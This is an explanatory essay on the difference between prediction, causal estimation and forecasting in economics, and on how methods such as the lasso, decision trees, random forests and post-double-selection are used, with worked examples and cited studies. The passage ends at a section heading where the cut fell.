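# Prediction, causal estimation and forecasting in economics, and how far economists use machine learning

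## Three questions economists ask of data: effects, predictions and forecasts

Empirical economics draws conclusions from data such as tax records, surveys, prices and experiments. Economists mostly use data to estimate causal effects, such as how much a higher minimum wage changes employment or how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay. Machine learning, also called statistical learning, developed around a different task, using past examples to derive a rule for predicting an outcome. Its practitioners judge these rules by their accuracy on examples not used to fit them. Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, noted that economics had adopted these methods more slowly than statistics, though economists were by then beginning to use them widely.

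Suppose a labour ministry records every registered jobseeker's age, schooling, last occupation, past earnings and earlier spells out of work. The ministry also runs a training course and may want to know how the course affects people's earnings. This is a question about a causal effect, the difference an intervention makes compared with what would have happened without it. The ministry may also want to know which registered jobseekers currently have undeclared work, meaning paid work that they hide from the authorities. Nobody has measured this, so the ministry would have to predict it, even though it concerns the present. Finally, the ministry may want to know how many people will be out of work next year, which calls for a forecast.

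The same records are used for all of these questions, and a few terms help to distinguish them. A feature is anything the ministry already knows about a person, such as age. Econometricians more often say "regressor" or "covariate". The outcome is what the ministry wants to know about. A parameter is a number that describes a whole population or a model of it, such as the average gap in pay between people who differ by one year of schooling. In traditional econometrics, as Athey and Imbens describe it, researchers first choose a parameter and then work out how precisely they can estimate it from a sample. Prediction means guessing a new person's unknown outcome from their known features. It requires a loss function, which specifies how heavily to penalize each error. The usual choice is the squared error, $(Y-\hat{Y})^2$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the guess, so an error of four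 months counts sixteen times as much as an error of one. For undeclared work, a yes-or-no outcome, the ministry might prefer a loss function that penalizes a false accusation more than a missed case.

The predictive task is to find a rule $f$ that predicts an outcome $Y$ from features $X$ with a small expected loss $E[(Y-f(X))^2]$. The causal task is to learn $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, the average difference between outcomes with and without the intervention. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats these as mathematically distinct problems, even when an analyst uses the same data and algorithm for both.

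### What the course does to earnings

Each jobseeker has two possible earnings figures for the year after the course: what the person would earn having taken it, $Y(1)$, and what the same person would earn without it, $Y(0)$. The effect of the course on that person is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this difference because, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains, we can observe only the figure that matches what the person did.

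The ministry therefore estimates the average effect instead, and it needs a comparison group whose earnings approximate what the trainees would have earned without training. Economists use the term "identification" for the assumptions and research design that justify this comparison. If the ministry allocates places by lottery, it can compare the winners with the losers, because only chance separates the two groups. If people choose whether to enrol, ambitious people may enrol more often, and they would have earned more even without training. Ambition is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

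An American programme of the 1970s shows how badly a poor comparison group can mislead. The National Supported Work demonstration gave up to twelve months of training to people with very bad job prospects, including school dropouts and former offenders, and a lottery decided who got in. In a 1986 study, Robert LaLonde compared 297 trained men with 425 men who had lost the lottery and found a gain of about 886 dollars in yearly earnings. He then replaced the lottery's losers with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the resulting estimates varied widely with the method and were often large and negative. Before the programme, the men in the experiment had earned about 3,000 dollars a year, while the men in the surveys had earned about 14,000 or 19,000,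 depending on the survey. The survey men were also older, better educated and far more often married.

Economists can try to correct such a comparison by adjusting for recorded features. This requires an assumption called unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded features, who gets the training is as good as random. Imbens and Xu reanalysed LaLonde's data with modern methods and found that the methods gave largely similar estimates once the comparison was limited to people who resembled each other. But the methods could agree even if the assumption were false. One way to probe the assumption is a placebo test, which estimates the training's "effect" on earnings in a year before the training began, when the true effect is zero. In LaLonde's data, the placebo estimates generally did not support the assumption.

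### Fitting a prediction rule and testing it

The question about undeclared work needs no stand-in group, because every person on the register either has such work or doesn't, and an inspector could in principle find out. The ministry can send inspectors to a random sample, record whom they catch, and look for a rule that predicts the result from data it holds on everyone on the register.

Samples of roughly this kind exist in the United States, where investigators re-examine a random draw of weekly unemployment insurance (UI) payments, about 24,000 a year according to the US Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* page. The department's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* lists earnings from casual employment among the things they check. The department uses these audits to estimate how much of its spending is improper and why, rather than to flag individuals, but an analyst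 could fit a prediction rule to records like these. Because investigators draw payments rather than people, someone who stays on benefit for a long time is more likely to be in the sample, and a rule fitted without correcting for this would give long-term claimants too much weight.

The online tutorial *Introduction to Machine Learning* sets out the steps for building a prediction rule. The analyst chooses a family of possible rules and a loss function, finds the rule in that family with the smallest loss on the sample, and then tests it on cases outside the sample. The features don't have to cause the outcome. The tutorial gives the example of predicting a place's distance from the equator from its average temperature, even though the distance affects the temperature and not the reverse.

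A very flexible family of rules can overfit, meaning that it fits coincidences in the sample. Suppose that two of the inspected jobseekers with hidden work happen to be 43-year-old former bakers. A flexible enough rule will treat all 43-year-old former bakers as suspects, although the coincidence will not recur in the next sample. The tutorial demonstrates overfitting on 500 simulated points by fitting polynomials, curves whose degree limits how many bends they can have, to half of the points. As the degree rises from 3 to 20, the error on that half keeps falling, but the error on the other half eventually starts to rise because the extra bends follow accidents of the first half. The opposite fault, underfitting, occurs when someone fits a straight line to points that lie along a curve.

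A hold-out test fits a rule on half of the sample and measures its error on the other half. This wastes some data, because the held-out cases contribute nothing to the rule. Cross-validation reduces the waste. The analyst divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits the rule on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The average of the five errors estimates how well the method will do on new cases from the same population.

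Cross-validation also helps analysts choose how flexible a rule should be. Regularisation limits flexibility, typically by adding to the fitting error a penalty that grows with the rule's complexity. A number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst tries many values and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validated error. An analyst who tries fifty versions on the same held-out records and keeps the best one should expect part of its score to be luck, so careful analysts set aside a final batch of records to test the chosen version.

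Causal estimation has no equally direct test. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) point out in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate from observational data, because the estimate depends on causal knowledge that the data do not contain.

### Why a biased rule can predict better

Regularisation looks odd to anyone trained in estimation, because it makes a rule wrong on average, and deliberately so. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the reason to a standard way of splitting the expected squared error. For a new person with features $x$,

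$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome among people with those features, and $\hat f$ is the analyst's fitted rule. Noise is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records, which no rule based on those records can remove. Bias is the difference between $f(x)$ and the rule's average prediction across all the samples the ministry might have drawn. Variance is how much the prediction would vary from one such sample to another. The three terms simply add up, because the noise in the new person's outcome is independent of the earlier sample. An economist testing a theory cares most about keeping bias low, but for prediction only the total matters, so a little bias is worth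 accepting if it brings a larger drop in variance.

Suppose the ministry wants to predict how many months a newly registered typesetter will be out of work. The true average is 10 months for typesetters and 8 for all jobseekers. Individual typesetters vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 months, so the noise variance is 36. The ministry has records of only four past typesetters. Their average is an unbiased guess, but its variance is 36/4 = 9. The average for all jobseekers is based on so many people that its variance is practically zero, but it is 2 months too low. The ministry could also guess halfway between the two averages.

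| Rule | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four typesetters | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Average of all jobseekers | 4 | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| Halfway between the two | 1 | 2.25 | 36 | 39.25 |

The unbiased rule comes last because there is so little data. With nine past typesetters, the two plain averages would tie at an expected error of 40, and with a hundred, the typesetters' own average would have an expected error of 36.36 and beat both alternatives. A real ministry couldn't fill in the table, since it doesn't know the true averages, but it can try several degrees of compromise across all its small occupations at once and see which gives the smallest errors on held-out people.

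The same thing happens in regression. Shmueli shows that leaving out a feature that truly belongs in the model can improve predictions when the data are noisy, the missing feature's influence is small, the features are strongly correlated or the sample is small. So a model that predicts better is not necessarily a truer one. Athey and Imbens cite a more general result from decision theory. When there are three or more features, some estimator that shrinks the coefficients towards zero has a lower expected squared error than ordinary least squares.

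### Regression, lasso, trees and forests

Linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the features. Least squares, the usual way of fitting it, picks the weights (or coefficients) that minimise the sum of squared errors in the sample. Economists also use regression to estimate causal effects, and then they are interested in one of the coefficients rather than the predictions.

The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimises

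$$\sum_i (Y_i-\beta^\top X_i)^2+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|,$$

where the $\beta_k$ are the coefficients. Raising $\lambda$ pulls them towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those features from the rule, and the method works even when there are more features than people.

A decision tree splits people into two groups at a cut-off on one feature, such as three years since their last job, and then splits each group again. Each split uses the feature and cut-off that reduce the squared error most. The prediction for a new person is the average outcome in the final group they fall into. A tree can keep splitting until its groups are tiny, so after growing a deep tree, analysts use cross-validation to decide how far to prune it.

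A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree uses a different random portion of the sample, and at each split the algorithm may consider only a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions lowers the variance.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* runs three of these methods on American housing data, predicting the logarithm of a home's value from 43 real features and 20 columns of random numbers included as decoys. On cases not used for fitting, the forest had a mean squared error of 0.589, the lasso 0.606 and the pruned tree 0.655, which are modest differences. The lasso gave non-zero coefficients to 49 of the 63 columns, so it kept at least six decoys, which is a good reason not to read much into which features a lasso keeps.

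### Time and intervention

The ministry's questions differ in two ways. The target may belong to the same period as the data or to a later one, and the ministry may want to know what happens in the ordinary course of events or what happens after someone intervenes.

| | Same period as the data | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **As things run** | Which registered jobseekers already have undeclared work? | How many people will be out of work next year? |
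| **After an intervention** | What did last year's course do to the earnings of those who took it? | What will earnings be next year if the ministry doubles the number of places? |

Forecasts can concern individuals as well as national totals. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, who had 553,980 spells of unemployment that began from 2010 to 2015. It aims to identify people at risk of staying out of work for more than a year, the legal threshold for long-term unemployment in Germany. About 15% of the spells lasted that long. On the day a person registers, nobody can check whether theirs will, so the forecaster has to assume that patterns from earlier years will continue. A nowcast falls between a prediction and a forecast. It estimates a statistic that is published late, such as gross domestic product (GDP), for the current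 period or one that has just ended.

The employment service of Flanders has used risk scores to decide which jobseekers its staff should contact first. According to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), nobody has given a serious argument that a person's predicted risk of long-term unemployment can also serve as an estimate of how much a programme would help that person.

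Questions in the bottom right-hand cell are the hardest to answer. The economist James Heckman sorted policy questions by how much theory they require, and *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) summarises the scheme. Evaluating a past intervention may require no theory beyond the statistical assumptions. Applying the result to another setting requires a view about what stays the same there. Forecasting the effects of an untried intervention requires a much more detailed model. For the ministry, the three cases would be last year's course, the same course in another region, and perhaps a wage subsidy that no government has yet paid.

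Evidence on training and other job programmes suggests that the middle step is risky. Card, Kluve and Weber, in *What Works?*, pooled over 200 evaluations and found that average effects were close to zero in the short run and more positive two to three years after a programme ended. Programmes were also more likely to show a benefit in a recession. A ministry that evaluated a course a few months after it finished might therefore scrap one that works, and a ministry that evaluated it in a recession could easily overestimate its benefits in a boom.

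Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and several co-authors have drawn a similar grid for social science in general. According to a summary by the Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, one axis separates explanation from prediction and the other separates observation from intervention. Hofman and his co-authors think researchers still rarely combine explanation and prediction by using causal relationships to predict outcomes nobody has yet seen.

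### What economists mean by "prediction"

Milton Friedman's "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. Friedman added that these need not be forecasts, although in everyday speech a prediction concerns the future. They may concern things that have already happened, provided that nobody has observed them yet or that the person making the prediction doesn't know about them. For example, a theory might imply that a certain event must have taken place in 1906, and a search of the records could then confirm or contradict this. Friedman's usage covers the ministry's guess about undeclared work, although he had in mind predictions derived from a theory, and a random forest needs no theory of why people hide their work.

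Economists and researchers in neighbouring fields still use these terms loosely. Shmueli defines predictive modelling as predicting "new or future observations", with forecasting as one case of it. Hernán and colleagues classify causal inference as "counterfactual prediction", and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) says its aim is "to predict the effects of interventions". Together, these definitions apply the word "prediction" to every cell of the grid. Economists also call the features in a regression "predictors" when they don't intend to predict anything with it. Shmueli asks for more care with all these words, and cites a 2005 article on financial markets that had "predictive power" in its title but inferred that power from how closely a regression fitted the data used to estimate it.

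Narrower definitions avoid most of this confusion. A prediction is a guess about an unobserved past, present or future outcome, based on observed features. A forecast is a prediction of something that has not yet happened when the forecaster makes it. "Causal effect" is the safer term for the difference an intervention makes, even though estimating one always involves a guess about an outcome that nobody saw.

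## Why an accurate prediction does not reveal a causal effect

A fitted regression gives an economist both coefficients, $\hat\beta$ ("beta-hat"), and predictions, $\hat y$ ("y-hat"). *Machine Learning* (Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) sorts empirical work by whether the researcher wants $\hat\beta$ or $\hat y$. Many economic questions are about $\hat\beta$, because under the right assumptions a coefficient measures how much schooling changes pay or how much a price changes sales. Machine learning is a set of tools for $\hat y$. Some of these tools, such as the lasso, also produce coefficients, but Mullainathan and Spiess warn economists not to treat them like ordinary estimates, because they are rarely consistent, meaning they generally don't settle on the true value as the sample grows.

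A model that predicts well may still have inaccurate coefficients, because very different coefficients can give almost the same predictions when features are correlated. Even a coefficient that hardly changes from one sample to the next can be far from any causal effect.

### Predicting the value of a house

Mullainathan and Spiess tried several methods of predicting the logarithm of a home's value, using the 2011 American Housing Survey, which covers 186,448 housing units. Their online appendix explains that they kept only the owner-occupied homes in the survey's metropolitan sample that had a recorded value above zero, which left 51,808. They drew 10,000 of these at random for fitting and held out the other 41,808. The features were 150 variables describing the home and its location, such as the number of rooms, the floor area and the census region, plus twelve indicators for missing answers.

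Ordinary least squares (OLS) was the benchmark. A regression includes only the combinations of features that researchers specify, and here they entered each variable on its own. They left out interactions, which would let the value of an extra bedroom depend on the size of the house, because including every pair would have produced more regressors than homes. A decision tree can capture interactions without the researchers specifying them, since each split applies only within a group created by earlier splits. The researchers also fitted a single tree, a lasso, a random forest of 700 trees, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions from the tree, the lasso and the forest using weights. They set the flexibility of each method by eight-fold cross-validation within the 10,000 homes, so no held-out home influenced any of the rules.

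They scored the rules by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a rule accounts for.

| Method | $R^2$, homes used for fitting | $R^2$, held-out homes | 95% interval, held-out homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 47.3% | 41.7% | 39.7–43.7% |
| Single tree | 39.6% | 34.5% | 32.6–36.5% |
| Lasso | 46.0% | 43.3% | 41.5–45.2% |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 45.5% | 43.6–47.5% |
| Ensemble | 80.4% | 45.9% | 44.0–47.9% |

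The forest's score fell by almost half on new homes, so its fit within the sample greatly overstated how well it predicts. It still scored higher than OLS, the lasso or the single tree. The tree did worse than OLS. Its score on new homes rose to 39.9% when Mullainathan and Spiess also tuned the minimum size of its groups.

The forest predicted better than OLS overall, but the gain varied with home value. Its squared error was 27% lower than that of OLS in the middle fifth of homes by value, only 3.5% lower in the cheapest fifth, and slightly higher in the most expensive fifth. The cheapest homes strongly affect the overall score because they account for roughly two thirds of the squared error of OLS, and none of the methods predicted them well.

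The intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty from which homes happened to fall in the hold-out sample. They take each fitted rule as given. A different draw of 10,000 homes would have produced different rules, and according to the appendix, this variation is very hard to estimate for many machine-learning methods. It may not matter much to someone who only wants to value houses, since the rule in hand has a known accuracy, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to interpret the rule.

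### Similar predictions from different coefficients

The lasso in this experiment gave the number of dining rooms a coefficient of zero. It would be a mistake to conclude that dining rooms don't matter for a home's value once the other variables are known. Mullainathan and Spiess mention a more consequential version of this mistake, in which someone fits a rule that predicts wages and reads the weight on race as a measure of discrimination. People are encouraged to read models this way by the "variable importance" scores that statistical software prints.

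To test how far such readings can be trusted, they randomly split the full set of homes into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each. They used the same penalty $\lambda$ for all ten, so that any differences would come from the data rather than the tuning. Each lasso left out more than half of the variables, but the excluded variables differed from part to part, and few variables showed a stable pattern. The $R^2$ stayed roughly constant, so the ten rules predicted house values about equally well despite using different variables. Cameron (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods in Economics*, draws the lesson for students that the lasso does not find the "correct" regressors, even when it gets the prediction function right.

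This happens because the features are correlated. Large houses have many rooms, so a rule based on floor area, the number of rooms or some mixture of the two can give much the same value. The lasso's penalty doesn't determine which is used, because it depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients. If both features are on the same scale, weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all receive the same penalty. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that the lasso tends to put the weight on one of several correlated variables and drop the rest.

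A rough calculation shows how easily chance can decide which variable is kept. Suppose floor area adds one percentage point to the $R^2$, and the number of rooms has no influence of its own but has a correlation of 0.99 with floor area. Replacing floor area with the number of rooms then keeps $0.99^2$, or 98%, of that point, which lowers the $R^2$ by 0.02 percentage points. If a little over half of the variation in house values stays unexplained, as in the experiment, the number of rooms will fit better than floor area in about a quarter of samples of 5,000 homes. With 150 variables, many of them weak and overlapping, there are many such near-ties.

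OLS faces the same ambiguity, but its standard errors show it. When two features are correlated at 0.99, the standard errors on their coefficients are about seven times as large as they would be if the features were unrelated, so an economist can see that the data can't separate rooms from area. The lasso gives one feature a nonzero coefficient and the other a zero, with no sign of the ambiguity. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) notes more generally that many selection methods return a single set of variables and no direct way to judge how uncertain that choice is.

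Attaching ordinary standard errors to the variables that survive doesn't solve this, because those variables were chosen using the same data. *The State of Applied Econometrics* gives the main condition for the usual confidence intervals to remain valid, that most of the true coefficients are exactly zero, but considers it unlikely to hold exactly in practice. When it fails, the intervals may contain the true value much less often than they should. The lasso needs a further condition to pick out the right variables, even in very large samples. Loosely, no irrelevant feature can be even moderately related to the relevant ones. Mullainathan and Spiess take their ten unstable fits as a sign that this is unrealistic for houses.

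Dropping a variable also changes the meaning of the coefficients that remain. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) gives the example of parents' education, parents' income and the child's education, which tend to rise together. If a model leaves one of them out, the coefficients on the others also reflect its relationship with the outcome. Economists call this omitted variable bias and usually worry about it when a variable is missing from the data, but the lasso can cause it by dropping a variable that the dataset includes.

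A rule that accurately predicts the values of homes outside its training data must have picked up some structure in the housing market, so Mullainathan and Spiess don't conclude that the algorithms find nothing. But the list of non-zero coefficients describes that structure poorly.

### A precise coefficient that is twice the causal effect

Limited data and overlapping features make coefficients unstable. But an accurate prediction may not reveal a causal effect even with unlimited data, a single feature and no regularization penalty.

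Let $A$ be a person's ability and $e$ all the reasons for staying in school that are unrelated to ability, both measured as deviations from the average. $A$ and $e$ are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Schooling is $D = A + e$, so more able people tend to get more of it. Earnings are $Y = D + 2A$. One more unit of schooling raises earnings by 1, and one more unit of ability raises them by 2 in addition to its effect through schooling.

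An analyst has data on schooling and earnings but not on ability. The variance of $D$ is 2, and its covariance with $A$ is 1. The regression slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}=\frac{2+2}{2}=2.$$

The best linear prediction is thus $\hat Y = 2D$, which has a variance of 8. The outcome $Y = 3A+e$ has a variance of 10, so the $R^2$ is 8/10, or 0.8. This is much higher than the $R^2$ of any of the methods that used 150 facts about a house.

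Now suppose a government gives everyone one more unit of schooling. Nobody's ability changes, so earnings rise by 1, half the slope of 2. The slope is larger because people with one more unit of schooling also have, on average, half a unit more ability, which adds another 1 to their earnings. An analyst predicting a stranger's pay should still use the slope of 2, because a person's schooling is also evidence of their ability.

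A larger sample makes the slope more precise without moving it towards 1. If $A$ and $e$ follow normal distributions, the standard error of the slope is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 with a hundred people and 0.001 with a million. With a million people, the analyst therefore gets a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer to the government's question.

A more sophisticated algorithm wouldn't help either, because with normal distributions $2D$ is the best possible prediction from schooling alone. A well-tuned forest would approximate the same straight line. In a second economy, ability plays no part and earnings are $Y = 2D + u$, where $u$ is independent of schooling and has variance 2. As in the first economy, the variance of schooling is 2, the variance of earnings is 10 and their covariance is 4. With normal distributions, data on schooling and earnings would therefore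 have the same distribution in both economies, yet an extra unit of schooling raises earnings by 1 in the first and by 2 in the second.

Economists say that in this case the data alone don't identify the effect. Athey defines an effect as identified if a researcher could learn it from an infinite amount of data with the same structure, and observes that machine learning adds little to questions of this kind. It is most useful for choosing flexible functional forms once the researcher has settled on the identifying assumptions. In the first economy, if a survey recorded ability, a regression of earnings on schooling and ability would give the correct coefficients of 1 and 2. But the analyst would still have to know that ability was the only confounder, and couldn't confirm that from the survey.

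### High prices in full hotels

In the schooling example, the predictive slope has the right sign but the wrong size. In Athey's best-known illustration, which is about hotels, even the sign is wrong.

Hotels publish their prices but rarely their occupancy. Suppose a chain wants to estimate its competitors' occupancy from their prices and other information, such as the weather and local events. This is a prediction problem, and high prices will predict full hotels because hotels use software that raises prices as rooms fill up. The chain might then ask what would happen if it reprogrammed its own software to charge 5% more in all circumstances. Nobody would expect that to fill more rooms. Prices and occupancy rise together in the data because strong demand, for instance during a trade fair, raises both.

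*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* cites studies of whole markets and of individual hotels that found the positive correlation in real hotel data, and attributes it to managers charging more when demand is high. Adding more features to the prediction model wouldn't reliably remove it, because managers may know things that the analyst's data don't contain. For example, a manager may raise the price after a wedding party calls about thirty rooms. Even if the data don't record the call, the price still reflects the extra demand.

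If the chain had once set prices at random, it could use the resulting data to answer the second question. More often an economist would look for an instrumental variable, something that shifts the price without otherwise affecting how many people want a room. The standard example is a change in the hotel's costs. The economist then uses only the price variation that comes from costs. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* explains that this is difficult for hotels because their demand changes constantly, while shocks to their costs are rare and hard to identify.

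Using only part of the variation also throws away information that helps prediction. Athey points out that an ordinary regression may explain most of the variation in sales while an instrumental variables regression on the same data explains very little. A forecaster would consider that a failure, but an economist who wants to estimate the effect of price may accept it to remove the confounder.

### What a hold-out test can score

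Mullainathan and Spiess could compare how accurately their methods predicted because they had both the predicted and the recorded value of every held-out home. No dataset records causal effects, because nobody observes the same jobseeker both with and without the training course, or the same hotel on the same night at two prices.

Estimating the effect again on the held-out data and comparing the two estimates helps with sampling error, because an estimate that came from a few odd cases is unlikely to recur, but it doesn't help with confounding. As Athey notes, when the identifying assumptions are false, the estimates can be biased in the same way in both sets of data. An analyst who splits a million people from the schooling example into halves will find a slope very close to 2 in each.

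Choosing between coefficients by their accuracy on held-out data favors the non-causal one. The rule $\hat Y = 2D$ misses by $A - e$, which gives a mean squared error of 2. The rule that uses the causal coefficient, $\hat Y = D$, misses by $2A$, which gives a mean squared error of 4. Any procedure that tunes for predictive accuracy will therefore move away from the causal coefficient. The ranking reverses if a lottery decides how much schooling people get. In the table, the lottery keeps the spread of schooling the same but removes its correlation with ability.

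| Rule | Error when people choose their schooling | Error when a lottery sets it |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat Y = 2D$ | 2 | 6 |
| $\hat Y = D$ | 4 | 4 |
| The average for everyone | 10 | 6 |

Under the lottery, the rule that did best before is no more accurate than one that ignores schooling. An ordinary hold-out sample can't show this because, like the fitting sample, it comes from the population in which people chose their own schooling. Similarly, Athey points out that a model containing the true effect of hotel prices will fit ordinary held-out data less well but will better describe what happens when a hotel changes its prices.

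Researchers can check a causal estimate by comparing it with the result of an experiment, such as one that assigns people by lottery. LaLonde did this for an American training programme of the 1970s. An experiment gives an average effect with its own sampling error, not the effect on each person, and researchers who have a suitable experiment will often use its result instead of a separate estimate. Econometricians have also built methods that use prediction for particular steps of a causal estimate, but they had to change what the algorithms optimise, and the methods still rest on identifying assumptions.

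### Whether "prediction versus estimation" is the right divide

In a 2016 blog post, the econometrician Francis Diebold objected to the usual contrast between machine learning and econometrics. He argued that both are about prediction, and that the real difference is between non-causal and causal prediction. Non-causal prediction estimates the outcome for a new person with given features, while causal prediction estimates how much an intervention would change that person's outcome. In both cases the analyst wants the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If the relationship is linear, the best estimate of the causal coefficient, $\hat\beta$, is also the best prediction of $\Delta y$, the change in the outcome produced by a one-unit intervention.

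In the schooling example, Diebold's two questions have different answers. Someone who arrives with one more unit of schooling than the last person should expect to earn 2 more than that person, while someone the government gives one more unit should expect to earn 1 more than they otherwise would. Both answers are predictions in this sense about the same economy.

A follow-up post, *Machine Learning vs. Econometrics, III* (2016), reports Dean Foster's suggestion that both fields can equally well be described as estimating things. Machine learning estimates conditional expectations, the average outcome among people with given features, while causal econometrics estimates partial derivatives. It matters which function one differentiates. When the distributions are normal, the conditional expectation of earnings given schooling $D$ is $2D$, and its derivative is 2. The causal effect is the derivative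 of $D + 2A$ with respect to $D$, holding ability $A$ fixed, which is 1.

I think the objection is useful, since it stops economists from treating any regression coefficient as causal merely because it came from a familiar method. The slope of 2 in the schooling example is non-causal because of the comparison behind it. OLS produced that slope, and a lasso with a negligible penalty would have given the same one.

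*Machine Learning vs. Econometrics, II* (2016) points out that causal work is only about half of econometrics. The other half, most notably time-series analysis, has made non-causal predictions for about a century. Mullainathan and Spiess likewise describe prediction as an old problem in econometrics for which machine learning provides new tools. In slides for a 2019 conference, *Off to the Races*, Diebold did assign $\hat\beta$ to econometrics and $\hat y$ to machine learning, but only for cross-section data, which cover many units at one time. For time series, he assigned $\hat y$ to both. The slides list habits that the two fields share in time-series work, such as accepting that every model is wrong, judging models by how well they predict outside the sample, and shrinking coefficients.

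Calling causal estimation a kind of prediction doesn't remove the practical difficulties. A hold-out test still can't score a prediction of $\Delta y$, so a causal prediction still needs an experiment or an identifying assumption. The objection also doesn't address the ten lassos, whose coefficients would be unreliable even for someone with no interest in causes. On a related issue, Diebold's third post says that econometricians and statisticians care more about putting probabilities on their uncertainty, whereas much of machine learning produces only a single best guess. That may be enough for a decision that depends only on how accurate the guesses are. An economist who wants to know how an extra year of schooling affects pay also needs a margin of error and a reason to believe that the estimate measures the effect of schooling.

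## How prediction methods are used inside causal estimation

In the schooling example, the regression slope was twice the true effect because the analyst had no data on ability. Suppose a survey has now recorded it. To isolate the effect of schooling, an economist needs to know how schooling and earnings each vary with ability. Econometricians call these two relationships nuisance functions because they are not of interest in themselves. Estimating them is an ordinary prediction problem, in which the economist predicts a person's schooling and earnings from their ability.

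OLS can adjust for a single confounder when the relationships are linear. But a survey may record hundreds of variables that could affect both schooling and earnings, and economists rarely know which matter or in what form. Parents' income might matter as a level, as a logarithm, or only in some regions. Machine learning can search through these possibilities, but errors from regularisation and overfitting then carry over into the causal estimate. Econometricians have therefore had to change how they use the predictions.

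### Choosing controls with two lassos

One simple approach is to fit a single lasso to earnings, with no penalty on schooling, and then run OLS with schooling and the controls the lasso keeps. But a lasso drops variables that add little to the prediction, and such a variable can still be a confounder.

Suppose ability directly raises earnings by only 0.05 per unit, rather than by 2 as before. Other influences, unrelated to schooling, add a variance of 1 to earnings, and the sample has 1,000 people. Ability's coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.045, so a lasso will usually drop it. But ability still raises schooling one for one, so without ability in the regression, the slope on schooling averages 1.025, with a standard error of 0.022. The bias is slightly larger than the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 80% of the time. With a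 large enough sample, the lasso would usually keep ability, but a smaller direct effect of ability on earnings would then cause the same problem.

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) proposed post-double-selection in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*. The researcher uses one lasso to find variables that predict the treatment, here schooling, and another to find variables that predict the outcome. The researcher then discards the shrunken lasso coefficients and runs an OLS regression of the outcome on the treatment, every variable that either lasso kept, and any others the researcher considers essential.

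In the example, ability stays in the model because it predicts schooling so well. A confounder now causes bias only if both lassos leave it out, so its links to treatment and outcome must both be weak. The bias from omitting it depends on the product of those links. If both are about 0.05, the bias is about 0.0025, less than a tenth of the standard error in a sample of 1,000.

The method can handle data with more candidate variables than people, and neither lasso has to select exactly the right variables. But the method needs "approximate sparsity", which means that a small number of the candidates, relative to the sample size, must be enough to approximate both relationships well. The guarantee fails if hundreds of confounders each matter a little.

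Belloni and his co-authors used post-double-selection to re-examine a contested 2001 claim by John Donohue and Steven Levitt that abortion reduced later crime in the United States. Donohue and Levitt had controlled for eight variables. Post-double-selection chose between eight and fourteen from a much broader set, depending on the outcome, and the estimated effect of abortion became imprecise. The most important addition was each state's initial abortion rate. With that rate in the regression, the data can't separate the effect of abortion from that of some other persistent difference between states, so the original claim is unproven but not refuted.

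*Machine Labor* (Angrist and Frandsen, 2019) reports more reassuring results on private colleges. In its sample of 14,238 American graduates, those from private colleges earned about 23% more than those from public ones. Adjusting for test scores, parents' income and other personal characteristics reduced the gap to about 15%. An earlier study by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared people who had applied to, and got into, similar colleges, reasoning that where people apply and are admitted reveals their ambition and ability. The gap disappears when graduates are compared in this way.

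Dale and Krueger could have described a set of colleges in many ways, however, and a sceptic could suspect them of picking a convenient one. Angrist and Frandsen therefore gave the lassos 384 candidate controls. Depending on how they set the penalty, post-double-selection kept 18, 100 or 112 of these controls, but the estimated gap stayed between 2% and 4%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Unstable variable selection makes a lasso a poor description of the housing market, but did little damage here because only the coefficient on private college mattered.

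For the most selective colleges, post-double-selection estimated a gain of 5% to 8%. Choosing controls by the outcome alone gave slightly higher estimates, except in one variant, where the lasso kept a single control and the estimate rose to about 25%. The study didn't strictly need lassos, since OLS with all 303 usable controls gave similar estimates to post-double-selection.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

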